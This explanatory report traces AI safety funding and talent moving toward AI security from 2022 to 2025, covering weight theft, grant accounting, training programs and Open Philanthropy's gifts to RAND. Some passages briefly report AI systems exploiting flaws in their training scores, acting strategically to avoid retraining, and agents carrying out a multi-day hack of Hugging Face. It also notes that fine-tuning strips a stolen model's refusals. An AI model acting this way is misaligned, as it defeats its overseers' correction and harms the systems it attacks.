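# Shifts in AI safety funding and organizational priorities toward AI security, 2022–2025

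## Model weights, alignment research and the funders behind both

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that aims to prevent harm from AI systems, above all catastrophic harm from very capable ones. The field was small for years; *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a count of grants last updated in January 2025, cites an estimate of about $9 million in funding for the whole field in 2017. Between 2022 and 2025, some of the field's donors, think tanks and nonprofits began to put money into AI security, which had been a side interest. AI security means protecting AI systems and the computers that run them from theft, tampering and sabotage. Many of the same donors also funded older lines of work, especially research on making AI systems behave as intended, which raised the question of whether the new spending came at the expense of that work.

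### What a thief would take

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which takes up terabytes for the most advanced models. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit policy research institute RAND, describes weights as the parameters that encode a model's core capabilities.

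Nearly all the expense of an AI model lies in producing its weights. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words. A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which the weights themselves may reveal, and computing power to run the model.

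Whoever steals a model's weights can also get around the developer's safeguards. Customers of a closed model send text to the developer's servers and receive text back, so the developer can screen requests, block dangerous answers and close the accounts of abusers. These controls don't apply to a stolen copy running on someone else's computers. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests, such as help with a biological weapon. A stolen copy keeps this training because it is part of the weights, but whoever holds the weights can undo the refusals with a modest amount of further training (fine-tuning).

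Most of the evidence for this comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Someone who steals a model's weights has the same technical access as someone who downloads them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically puts a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities but leaves them intact, so a little more training revives them. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training unintentionally, even when the datasets are harmless and commonly used, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

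Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive hostile fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit EleutherAI, filtered text about biological hazards out of the training data so that the model never learned the material. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that this method made a model over ten times more resistant to learning it later than safeguards added after training did. It also reports that the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, which is not much work for someone able to steal a leading model's weights. Nobody can recall a copy once it leaks, and by 2024 RAND had counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked.

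### Alignment, security and governance

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers or users intend. One example is scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check on their own. Open Philanthropy is the field's largest philanthropic funder, and *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, a 2025 essay by Berger and Oehlsen on its grantmaking, lists scalable oversight among the research they find valuable.

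A typical AI security project is an interface that lets a company's staff and customers use a model without being able to read out all of its weights. RAND also lists source code, training data and the integrity of the model, meaning that nobody has secretly altered it, among the things to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, covers the research know-how behind the models. This know-how is much harder to contain than weights, which a company can keep on a few guarded servers, because it is spread across chat messages, documents and researchers' memories.

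AI governance is research and advocacy on laws, standards and institutions for AI. A *Request for Proposals* from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, invited governance proposals on policy, law, international coordination and strategic analysis. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large AI developers to adopt certain safety and security practices. Berger and Oehlsen list it among useful policy proposals. A grant for work on such legislation funds governance work that is partly about security.

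A good deal of work could fairly be labelled either safety or security. For example, researchers test how well an AI model can hack to learn whether it is dangerous, which is a safety question, and the results also help defenders anticipate attacks. The AI Safety Fund paid for a University of Illinois project on the cybersecurity risks of AI agents, according to the *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. Berger and Oehlsen put tests of hacking ability under "visibility" and information security under "safeguards", so a total for "safeguards" alone would leave out the tests.

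Secure hardware for evaluations also fits more than one funding category. An outside evaluator may need deep access to a model, while the developer fears that such access will let the weights leak. Specially protected chips could let the test run without either side revealing its secrets. A funder could classify the project as safety evaluation, as security, or as governance if its purpose is to help a regulator. The tamper-resistant training of O'Brien and colleagues is just as hard to classify, since it changes the model's behavior to hinder anyone who obtains the weights.

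### The case for paying for security, and the case against

Some people in AI safety came to want security funded because much of what they hoped to gain from alignment depended on model weights not being stolen. Even if a company trained a powerful model that did what it should and refused what it should refuse, someone could steal the weights and retrain the model to serve other ends. The alignment work on that model would then protect nobody from the thief. Timing was also a concern. RAND wrote in 2024 that, if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would take investment well beyond the existing trajectory, and that it had to start at once.

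The case for charitable funding is less obvious because, as RAND acknowledges, AI companies have a commercial reason to guard their most valuable asset. But a company weighs its own losses, and the theft of a dangerous model could do far more harm to the public. RAND also observes that discussions of corporate security often leave out the most serious attackers, states running high-priority operations. It is therefore reasonable for philanthropists to fund research, standards and preparation against such attackers, but the case for subsidizing ordinary defenses that a company would buy anyway is weak.

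However, a perfectly guarded model can still be misaligned, in which case the danger comes from the model itself. Berger and Oehlsen note that AI systems have exploited flaws in how their trainers score them and have behaved strategically to avoid retraining. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, which Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions. Better protection against theft by outsiders would not have changed how the agents tended to behave, although broader security measures, such as stronger containment, might have limited what they could reach.

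It is also unclear how much time guarding model weights gains. The Singapore Consensus puts the best downloadable models only several months behind the leading closed ones, and RAND accepts that there is no point in securing copies of a model that its developer has already published. A lead of several months could still matter a great deal if the next closed models are the first truly dangerous ones. But the benefit lasts only as long as developers of open models refrain from publishing models that dangerous, and security spending at other companies will not make them refrain.

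Advocates of security and advocates of alignment research disagree less about facts than about which failure is more likely and how much another million dollars would help prevent each. People who expect a foreign state to steal model weights within a few years will rank security high, while those who think nobody yet knows how to align a very capable model will see security as a way to keep a dangerous model in its developer's hands.

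### Who pays and who receives

Foundations supply much of the money. Most of what Coefficient Giving directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's staff investigate and choose the grants, but according to its *Grantmaking Process*, the organization that employs most of them generally does not pay grants itself. It sends recommendations to an affiliated body or to an outside partner such as Good Ventures or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which does legal checks and then pays. One grant can therefore be listed under two donors' names.

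Other donors work through advisers. Longview Philanthropy, for example, designs giving strategies for wealthy people and moves most of its money by recommending grants, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of the field's donors. Regrantors take money from larger donors and pass it on, usually in smaller amounts. The Long-Term Future Fund got about 40% of its 2022 funding from Open Philanthropy, and its median AI safety grant was $25,000, roughly a tenth of Open Philanthropy's median.

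Funding recipients include universities, think tanks such as RAND, which produce research for policymakers, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. Governments also run their own institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, with public money that does not appear in philanthropic databases.

### How grant totals mislead

The main difficulty in measuring AI safety funding is that money promised in one year may be paid in another, a problem foreign aid statisticians faced much earlier. The OECD's *ODA* (2024), a guide to aid statistics, separates commitments, which show what a donor intends to give, from disbursements, the payments made in a year. The OECD records a commitment in full in the year it is signed, even if the money will be paid over several years. It warns that commitments and disbursements in the same year are not directly comparable, because the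 disbursements may come from earlier commitments.

Private grants raise the same problem, because a multi-year grant can be counted entirely in the year it is authorized. Candid, a nonprofit that gathers data on about three million grants a year, gives the example in its *Grants data fact sheet* of $5 million authorized in 2020 for five years, which appears as a single $5 million grant in 2020. The *Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* likewise inflates its 2021 figure by including all of Open Philanthropy's five-year, $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research center at Berkeley. The use of multi-year grants has grown along with their size. In 2026, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research.

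This can badly distort a trend. For example, a hypothetical foundation gives $6 million a year to alignment research, always in one-year grants. In January 2023, it also signs a $12 million grant to a security laboratory, paid in three equal yearly installments.

| Year | Total committed | Total paid | Security's share of commitments | Security's share of payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $6m | $6m | 0% | 0% |
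| 2023 | $18m | $10m | 67% | 40% |
| 2024 | $6m | $10m | 0% | 40% |
| 2025 | $6m | $10m | 0% | 40% |

Measured by commitments, the budget triples in 2023 and collapses a year later, which an observer could misread as security taking over the foundation and the foundation then losing interest. The laboratory receives $4 million every year throughout. Averaging commitments over 2023 to 2025 gives $10 million a year, the amount actually paid. The OECD notes that moving averages smooth out jumps of this kind. Averaging also makes it less clear when the change began.

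Even a one-year grant can be paid the year after it is approved. In 2024 Coefficient Giving's median time from approval to payment was 22 days for American nonprofits and 76 days for foreign universities, so a typical grant approved in November for a foreign university was paid the following year.

Grant labels are a separate source of error. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $2.5 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025), Matheny divided the gift among a technology policy training program, RAND's graduate school, a center for China studies and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. The funder files all of it under risks from advanced AI, and the entry does not show how much of it is for AI security.

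Programs that cover several subjects cause a similar problem. *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, a Coefficient Giving program notice, invites applications in technical alignment, AI governance, information security and economics. Candid says that when a grant carries several subject codes, it lacks the information to split the dollars among them. Counting the whole grant under every code overstates each subject's funding, and the subject totals then add up to more than the donor spent.

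A tally can also count money twice when it passes through more than one organization. Some of Open Philanthropy's gift to the Long-Term Future Fund, for example, reappears in the fund's own grants, so the *Overview* removes the overlap. Adding sums from recipients' announcements carries the same risk. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments to one nonprofit for 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, which may already be included in the donors' own totals.

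Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that the funder usually lists a grant within a few months of making it, but in rare cases withholds one because publicity could endanger the grantee or undermine the work. Security projects seem more likely than most to be withheld, so public databases may understate security funding somewhat, though by how much is unknown.

### Three meanings of a shift

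The claim that AI safety funding shifted toward security can mean that security received more dollars than before, that it received a larger fraction of the total, or that it received money that would otherwise have gone to alignment. People often switch between these meanings, but the evidence for each is different.

The invented foundation's security funding rose from nothing to $4 million a year, or 40% of its total payments. Alignment's share fell from 100% to 60%, even though alignment researchers received the same $6 million in each of the four years. In a fast-growing field, security spending can also double while its share shrinks.

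Showing that security took money from alignment is much harder, because it requires some idea of what the donor would otherwise have done. A drop in alignment funding just as security funding rises would be suggestive. A flat alignment budget proves little either way, since the foundation might have raised it to $10 million if the security laboratory had never applied. Better evidence would be a donor's own account of the choice, or a fixed budget that both kinds of work had to share. The two can also compete for staff time, which Coefficient Giving said in 2026 was the main limit on its work. Under that limit, time a grantmaker spends on a security proposal is unavailable for alignment proposals, even if the funder has money left.

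## Career advice and training grants in information security

Before AI safety funders spent much on security, a few people in the field tried to find staff for it. In 2019, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy published a post called *Information security careers for GCR reduction*. They suggested that some people who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks (GCRs), such as engineered pandemics and AI disasters, train in information security. This work involves keeping unauthorized people from reading or altering information. They drew on their experience as grantmakers but wrote that the post was not an official position of their employer.

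Their main worry about AI was that states and other increasingly skilled attackers would try to steal from leading AI projects. A successful theft could put the world's most advanced system in malicious or careless hands. It could also speed up a race between developers and leave less time for alignment research. Even a developer with a comfortable lead might cut its safety checks short if it feared that someone would steal the model in the meantime. On this view, security helps alignment by preserving time for it. They also saw a need for security in biology, where researchers who look for gaps in the defenses against pathogens produce notes that could be useful to a state weapons program.

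In February 2018, Open Philanthropy had begun looking for a full-time security expert who could judge which measures were worth having, help grantees put them in place and build up the field. More than a year later it had found nobody. Senior security professionals told Zabel and Muehlhauser that it was a "seller's market". Talented people could choose among jobs that paid six or seven figures and carried more prestige. Open Philanthropy also knew too little about security to assess candidates easily, and it was wary of letting a newcomer learn its grantees' security weaknesses. Grantees might also feel unable to refuse help from someone their funder had hired.

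One reader who had hired security consultants commented that it was no harder than other hiring, and guessed that $200 or more an hour would buy standard advice on protecting cloud servers. According to the reply, Open Philanthropy wanted someone closer to a security officer, who could think through unfamiliar threats such as targeted attacks by states. The shortage is therefore narrower than it first sounds, but also harder to fix, since a short course can teach the standard advice but not that kind of judgment.

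The grantmakers Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that the whole field of catastrophic risk reduction had room for about 3 to 15 security experts in 2019, mostly in AI. They thought it more likely than not that demand would pass 25 within ten years, and "plausible" that it would pass 75. Their best guess was that interested people should train on a top team at a company like Google, or perhaps at an intelligence agency, but they had done little research on the best route. They recommended switching to security only to people who could accept not finding a directly relevant job within a couple of years. One reader commented that the post had led them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google, which was about to start. Someone later asked in the thread where the rotation had led, but nobody answered.

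### 80,000 Hours and the case for mission-minded staff

In May 2022, Jeffrey Ladish, then on the security team at the AI company Anthropic, and Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher, wrote a follow-up to the 2019 post. They argued that keeping ordinary criminals out of an AI project is difficult but manageable, while keeping out a capable state would take an extraordinary effort. An AI system depends on many researchers' laptops, rented cloud computers and outside suppliers, and an attacker needs only one way in. Ladish and Heim wanted the work to start early because security is hard to add to a finished system.

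Ladish also contributed to Jarrah Bloomfield's *80,000 Hours career review*, a January 2023 article for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social benefit. Bloomfield recommended information security jobs at organizations that handle dangerous knowledge, including AI laboratories, biological researchers and the foundations that fund work on catastrophic risks. Bloomfield warned that many employers keep a security team mainly to satisfy regulators and customers, and that people on these teams often realize they are making little difference.

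In April 2023, 80,000 Hours added information security to its priority paths, the careers it ranks highest for impact. *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* repeated the 2019 post's worries about theft and racing, and added that people at AI laboratories often told 80,000 Hours that security roles were very important and hard to fill. It also argued that the personal risk was low, since anyone who failed to find a high-impact job would still have a marketable skill. In support, it cited a US government projection that jobs for information security analysts would grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031. That projection covers banks and retailers as well as AI companies, so it suggests that trainees would find work somewhere, but strong demand elsewhere also makes it harder for AI safety groups to attract them.

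The recommendation also depended on the claim that AI safety groups need security staff who share their aims. Otherwise, the groups could hire ordinary professionals, and people worried about AI would have little reason to retrain. A reader of Bloomfield's review asked why an organization couldn't explain its special concerns to a contractor. A respondent described a company that had tried this. Its contractors knew about its altruistic goals but still wrote policies that urged staff not to cost the company a sale. The respondent also said that many security professionals explicitly don't try to defend against states and ignore harm to outsiders. These are anecdotes, but they fit Open Philanthropy's own trouble in 2018 and 2019. They show that briefing contractors can fail, but they don't show that altruists with a year or two of training would do better than experienced specialists.

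### Three small grants

Open Philanthropy funded information security training and services. It recommended $139,228 to Effective Altruism Israel for a pilot program to develop information security talent. Much of AI safety's early support came from effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good. Conjecture, an AI safety company, received $223,134 for a four-week AI security bootcamp meant to train twenty participants, or about $11,000 each. Wavefront Security received $206,464 to provide subsidized cybersecurity services to nonprofits.

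The Conjecture grant probably dates from 2025. In June of that year, *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* (Gade, Michelfeit and Li, 2025) invited applications for a four-week course in London, held from August 4 to 29 with Open Philanthropy's support. Gade works at Conjecture, and the course's length and subject match the grant. The Wavefront grant dates from 2023 or later, since the company started in 2023, according to Impactpool's *Wavefront Security*. Wavefront sets up login policies and document access rules for clients such as AI safety evaluators and biosecurity groups, so its grant paid for basic protection of the field's own organizations rather than training.

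The three grants total $568,826, or $362,362 without Wavefront. Open Philanthropy gave more than all three combined, $612,470, to cover operating costs and office space for MIT AI Alignment, a student group. Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* dates that grant to December 2023.

A closer match for the bootcamp grant is the $223,569 given to Conjecture for the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which teaches machine learning skills to people interested in AI safety. The two grants differ by $435, but the accelerator received more in total because it had a second grant through another organization.

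In addition to these three grants, Open Philanthropy's affiliated Action Fund gave the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative $180,000 in 2024 for a "bootcamp on cybersecurity", according to US tax filings collected in Grantable's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*. This brings the training grants to $542,362 and all four grants to $748,826. Through its *Pattern Labs* grant of February 2024, Open Philanthropy promised $6.8 million over two years for software and analysis to reduce the security risks of advanced technologies, about nine times as much as the four grants combined. The training grants were too small to matter much to either budget, so if security drew a serious amount of money away from alignment, it did so through research grants as large as Pattern Labs.

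### Chaver's shortlist

Abbey Chaver, who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), listed the main lines of work in information security that bear on catastrophic AI risk and estimated how many people contributed to each. She called the investigation "relatively shallow" and the opinions her own. Based on it, she shortlisted five neglected problems, which she called AI infrastructure security. The first problem covers both theft and sabotage, which she counted separately.

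| Problem | What the work involves | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping models confidential | Preventing theft of weights and algorithms | 30–40 |
| Keeping models intact | Checking training data and guarding against sabotage during development | 30–50 |
| Authorization against misuse | Checking who may use or develop powerful models, and stopping large-scale use of stolen ones | 2–10 |
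| Secure compute verification | Confirming what a data center's computers are training or running | 20–30 |
| Safe use of untrusted AI labor | Giving AI agents limited permissions and monitoring what they do inside a laboratory | 5–15 |
| Rogue deployments | Preventing, detecting and shutting down AI systems that run without authorization | 1–5 |

The ranges add up to between 88 and 150 people, and Chaver's own total is about 120. Many of them work on these problems only part of the time, so she put the full-time equivalent at 40 to 60. She gave much higher estimates for two areas she left off the list, with 150 to 200 people securing critical infrastructure and 120 to 150 securing code written by AI. Chaver thought that critical infrastructure and tests of models' hacking ability were already relatively well funded and received plenty of attention. By contrast, she considered it highly unlikely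 that anyone outside the AI safety community would take up work against rogue AI.

Chaver made her estimates by listing organizations and guessing how many people at each worked on relevant projects, and she expected to have missed independent and non-public research. The amount of non-public research could be large, since AI companies have good reason to keep their security measures secret. Theft of weights may therefore be less neglected than her estimate of 30 to 40 people suggests. Her estimate of one to five people working on rogue deployments would have to be far too low for that problem to be crowded.

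A small headcount also doesn't show that more people would achieve much. In Chaver's favor, many security problems are well defined and have tested techniques, whereas much other technical AI safety work is more speculative. The same defenses should also remain useful if AI systems come to be built differently. She also listed objections that she called reasonable. A truly superintelligent AI might evade any protection, in which case only alignment would help. Strong security could also leave power concentrated in a few hands, or tempt a rival state to strike first. The first objection matters most for the choice between security and alignment, and its strength depends on how capable the AI is. Chaver considered her shortlist most important if AI becomes dangerous before anyone has solved alignment. In that case, defenses against moderately capable systems could gain time even if they eventually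 failed.

According to Chaver, the main shortage is of people. She wanted mid-career security engineers from leading AI companies, the largest cloud providers or national security agencies, as well as engineers who know AI hardware and infrastructure, people who can write technical standards, and founders. Policy institutes such as RAND were already producing proposals, but few organizations outside the AI companies could turn them into working technology. A funder can't simply spend more, because for many proposals there is no organization yet to fund. Chaver's post therefore pointed readers to Coefficient Giving's funding for career changes and new organizations.

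Chaver's estimate suggests that the field grew faster than Zabel and Muehlhauser thought likely in 2019. They gave better than even odds of demand for more than 25 experts by 2029, and Chaver found the equivalent of 40 to 60 full-time workers several years before that date. The figures are only loosely comparable, because Zabel and Muehlhauser were predicting jobs for security experts across AI and biosecurity, while Chaver counted contributors to selected AI problems, some of whom may be policy researchers with no security training.

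### Who moved into security work

The advice changed direction as the field grew. In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped to turn people worried about catastrophe into security experts. *AI security*, a new career review published by 80,000 Hours in 2026, mainly addresses people who are already security experts, arguing that they can learn what they need about AI much faster than an AI specialist can learn security. As an example of what the field lost without them, the review says that early researchers in AI control, who design safeguards against AI systems that may be working against their operators, overlooked useful ideas from sandboxing, an established method of isolating untrusted software. Newcomers can still enter through research fellowships, but 80,000 Hours considers the work a much better fit for people with experience.

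Gade and colleagues designed their London bootcamp for AI safety researchers and engineers early in their move into security. They taught cryptography and networks, then the security of AI chips and supply chains, then attacks on models themselves. Each participant finished with a supervised project, such as reproducing a major cyberattack in a controlled setting. The AI Security Forum's *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security* is also free and open to people with no security background. Each day of its two-week syllabus, participants study a weakness, often through a famous breach, and then build the defense that might have stopped it. When the London course ran again, for a week in Singapore in April 2026, its organizers instead sought 10 to 12 professionals with at least five years of hands-on security work.

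This change matters for alignment research even though the grants were small. When an alignment researcher retrains in security, alignment has one fewer researcher, and no grant database records this. Recruiting a security engineer from a cloud company takes nothing from alignment research except the time of whoever explains the AI side. The later approach therefore competes less with alignment for people, although it means bidding against employers that pay very well.

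Nobody has published figures on how many participants in the London course, the Israeli pilot or the AI Security Forum's bootcamp went on to security jobs. The organizers describe only their intended curriculum and audience. Without records of where participants worked before and after, even a full class would be little evidence of the programs' effect, since some participants might have moved into security anyway. The AI Security Forum also planned an event for about 200 people in Las Vegas in August 2025, with the security of model weights among its themes. The event is a sign of interest, but the invitation went to researchers, engineers and policymakers, many of whom presumably had related jobs already.

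MATS is one of the main research fellowships in AI safety, and its initials now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. Its summer 2026 program was its largest, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and included a Compute Infrastructure track. For autumn 2026, it offered a Systems Security track covering the protection of model weights, data centers and chip supply chains. Its stated reason is that theft or tampering can undo successful alignment research. One group of fellows was to work with the Security Level 5 Task Force, which is developing defenses against the most capable states. MATS asks applicants to this track for depth in systems or security work, and says that strong candidates have come from technology companies' security teams, chip design and government.

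MATS, a program built around alignment, now reserves places for security through its new track, but its alumni figures don't show how many former fellows went into security. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security", without separating the three. A survey of 123 alumni in the third quarter of 2025 grouped employers into broad categories, such as AI safety organizations, leading AI companies, government and universities. The results therefore don't distinguish former fellows who guard model weights at an AI company from those who do alignment research there. Participation was voluntary, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond.

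The best indirect evidence of the advice's effect is the continuing shortage. In 2026, 80,000 Hours still described people with security experience as scarce within AI safety, especially in infrastructure security, hardware and verification. Seven years of encouragement had not filled the gap, but demand had also risen, so the advice may have brought in a good number of people without keeping up with demand.

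## Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND

Open Philanthropy gave about half a million dollars in training grants for information security. It gave RAND far more, $32 million in six gifts between April 2023 and May 2025, all filed under risks from advanced AI. RAND was an unusual partner for a funder close to effective altruism. It began after the Second World War as a research project for the US Army Air Forces, and the armed forces are still among its main clients. According to RAND's *How We're Funded*, the Army, the Air Force, the office of the secretary of war and other national security agencies supplied $184.9 million of its $469.7 million in revenue, or 39%, in the 2025 fiscal year.

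*How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy's Most Important Partners* calls RAND's $400 million fundraising campaign a huge bet because RAND had not depended much on private donors before. In the 2025 fiscal year, RAND received $59.2 million from contributions, about 13% of its revenue, and another $32.2 million from foundations.

### A president the funder already knew

Jason Matheny became RAND's president in July 2022, after leading White House policy on technology and national security, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Jason Matheny*. He had earlier directed IARPA, the research agency that develops technology for US intelligence services, and had worked at Oxford University and the World Bank, according to *Dr. Jason Matheny*, a profile by the think tank CNAS.

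Between his jobs at IARPA and the White House, Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of the center's funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Open Philanthropy had therefore already given a much larger sum to an institution run by Matheny when it made its first gift to RAND, nine months after he took over there.

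Open Philanthropy also cited Matheny when explaining its first gift. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, the entry for that gift, says that Open Philanthropy's staff were impressed by Matheny's work at IARPA, CSET and the White House, and thought RAND was well placed to use the money. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the gift, had co-written the 2019 post urging people to go into information security, so he cared about AI security, but the entry doesn't give that as a reason.

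RAND could also offer long-standing ties to government, which a young AI safety nonprofit could not. Sella Nevo, who runs RAND's AI center, argues in *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) that the center both understands the technology and has credibility with the national security community. The claim is plausible, even though it comes from the center's own director, because governments hold much of what is known about state hackers, and officials are more likely to share it with an institution they have worked with for decades.

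### Six gifts, and perhaps a seventh

| Date | Amount | Matheny's allocation |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5m | Technology policy training, research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5m | Technology policy training, graduate school, China center, research fund |
| April 2024 | $2.5m | Technology policy training, research fund |
| July 2024 | $5m | Several initiatives |
| August 2024 | $6m | Technology and Security Policy Center |
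| May 2025 | $2.5m | Technology policy training, graduate school, China center, research fund |
| **Total** | **$32m** | |

The largest gift added the graduate school and the China center to the two original uses. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* dates it to October 2023. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* records a smaller gift six months later for only the original two uses. The $5 million gift is the least well documented. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists it among related grants with the year 2024, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*, the entry for the August gift, mentions earlier support in July 2024.

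Open Philanthropy committed $16 million in 2023, $13.5 million in 2024 and $2.5 million in 2025. The drop in 2025 may be misleading, because Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* reproduces an entry for another $10 million, given in September 2025 and spread over three years. It funded Canary, a joint project of RAND and the nonprofit METR that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The table leaves this gift out because the entry is a copy on a third-party site. Including it would bring the total to $42 million. No gift dated 2026 appears to have been published yet.

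According to Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, which draws on US tax filings, Good Ventures paid RAND $39.3 million in nine grants during 2023 and 2024, almost $10 million more than the AI gifts of those two years. The extra money probably went to biosecurity, for which Open Philanthropy recommended a separate $14 million gift, also to be spent at Matheny's discretion. The filings show no single payment of $6 million, so Good Ventures may have paid the August 2024 gift in installments, or another body may have paid part of it.

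Looking up the donor by name is also inconclusive. For the 2025 fiscal year, RAND lists the National Philanthropic Trust "as recommended by Coefficient Giving" among its unrestricted donors and doesn't list Good Ventures at all, although Good Ventures has its own entry for the May 2025 gift.

### How much of it was for security

Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend all six gifts, and he chose the purposes in the table. The entries don't list an amount for each purpose, and the tax filings list all nine payments as "general support".

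The research fund was meant to inform policymakers about "emerging technology and security priorities", and the August 2024 gift went to a center with "Security" in its name. In both cases the word appears to mean national security, which covers competition with China as much as the theft of AI models. Anyone who searched a grants database for "security" could mistakenly count millions of dollars for general technology policy as AI security funding.

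Based on the gift entries alone, the lower bound on the amount spent on AI security is zero, because none of the stated purposes mentions protecting AI systems and Matheny could in principle have spent everything on training, China studies and other research. The real figure is very probably higher, since RAND published security research in these years, including its study of how to secure model weights, and donors supported much of the work at the center that did this research.

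A reasonable upper bound on security spending is $26 million. This excludes the $6 million for the Technology and Security Policy Center, which worked on AI policy, and assumes that the rest went to security. That assumption is certainly too generous, because $21 million of the $26 million came in gifts that also paid for policy training. Counting policy research about AI security as security spending would add back the $6 million and raise the upper bound to $32 million.

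Judging by staff numbers, the figure is probably near the bottom of this range. According to job advertisements, RAND's present AI center has about 75 full-time staff and two AI security teams with more than 15 researchers between them, or roughly a fifth of the staff. A fifth of $32 million is $6.4 million. This is only a guess, since the advertisements describe a later period, other donors also funded the center, and some of the gifts went to other parts of RAND. If the guess is roughly right, RAND's security work received about as much from these gifts as Pattern Labs did from its single $6.8 million grant, whose purpose was explicit.

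### From two centers to one

RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division initially included the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP), which worked on AI policy, and the Meselson Center, which covered AI security and biosecurity. TASP's founding director, Jeff Alstott, had a career much like Matheny's. SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a conference biography, lists a job as a program manager at IARPA, followed by posts at the National Security Council and the White House science office.

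RAND later merged the two into the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). They had grown to about 75 full-time staff in less than three years, according to *Associate Director of Operations, CAST*, a RAND job posting for someone to manage ten operations and administrative employees. Nevo, the founding director, came from Google, where he led a team that used machine learning for flood forecasting and other humanitarian projects.

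AI security is one of eight research areas that RAND lists for CAST. The others include AI's energy needs, the computing power behind it, technology policy, and "mirror life", a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules that could endanger humans, animals and plants. The security area covers protecting advanced AI systems, measuring how well such systems can hack, and studying what that ability means for strategy. RAND advertised for a leader of this area to oversee 15 to 30 people and develop threat models, security designs and tests of hacking ability. Erich Devendorf now heads AI security at the center, according to RAND's *Staff* page.

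The center's security work includes advising the US government and leading AI companies on building data centers that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. Nevo explained in the 2026 interview that this is so hard because such states can spend billions of dollars and combine hacking with physical break-ins and insiders. A company that defends only its network would still be exposed to break-ins and insiders.

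The China center that Matheny supported with the gifts is in the same division as CAST but is not part of it. RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026) lists a China Research Center alongside CAST and a third center, on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence. Chorev, a former State Department official, took over the division in March 2026. This structure matters when adding up the money, because the division's growth includes a good deal of foreign policy research that has little to do with guarding AI systems.

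CAST also runs RAND's side of Canary, a project started with about $38 million raised by the Audacious Project, a group of donors hosted by the conference organization TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), about $17 million of that was for METR, which leaves about $21 million, presumably for RAND. The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) states the project's goal as making it possible by 2027 to put any new AI system through rigorous safety tests before release.

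Canary tests AI models for dangerous abilities, especially in biology. By July 2026, Nevo reported, AI models could use remotely operated laboratories to design and make various worrying products without human help, and were getting closer to making pathogens on their own. A company can learn from such a result that a model is worth guarding, but the result doesn't protect the model from theft. RAND's discretionary research funds also support related work, according to RAND's *Canary*, so some of Open Philanthropy's unrestricted money may have gone into testing AI systems before the dedicated gift of 2025.

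Other donors known for funding AI safety have supported RAND. In the 2025 fiscal year, Longview Philanthropy made unrestricted gifts, while Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Effektiv Spenden, a German organization that channels donations to charities, gave for particular purposes that RAND doesn't publish. RAND says only that each of the three gave at least $100,000. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate, gave $1 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy's gifts were much larger than any amount on record from these donors.

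### The dispute over influence in Washington

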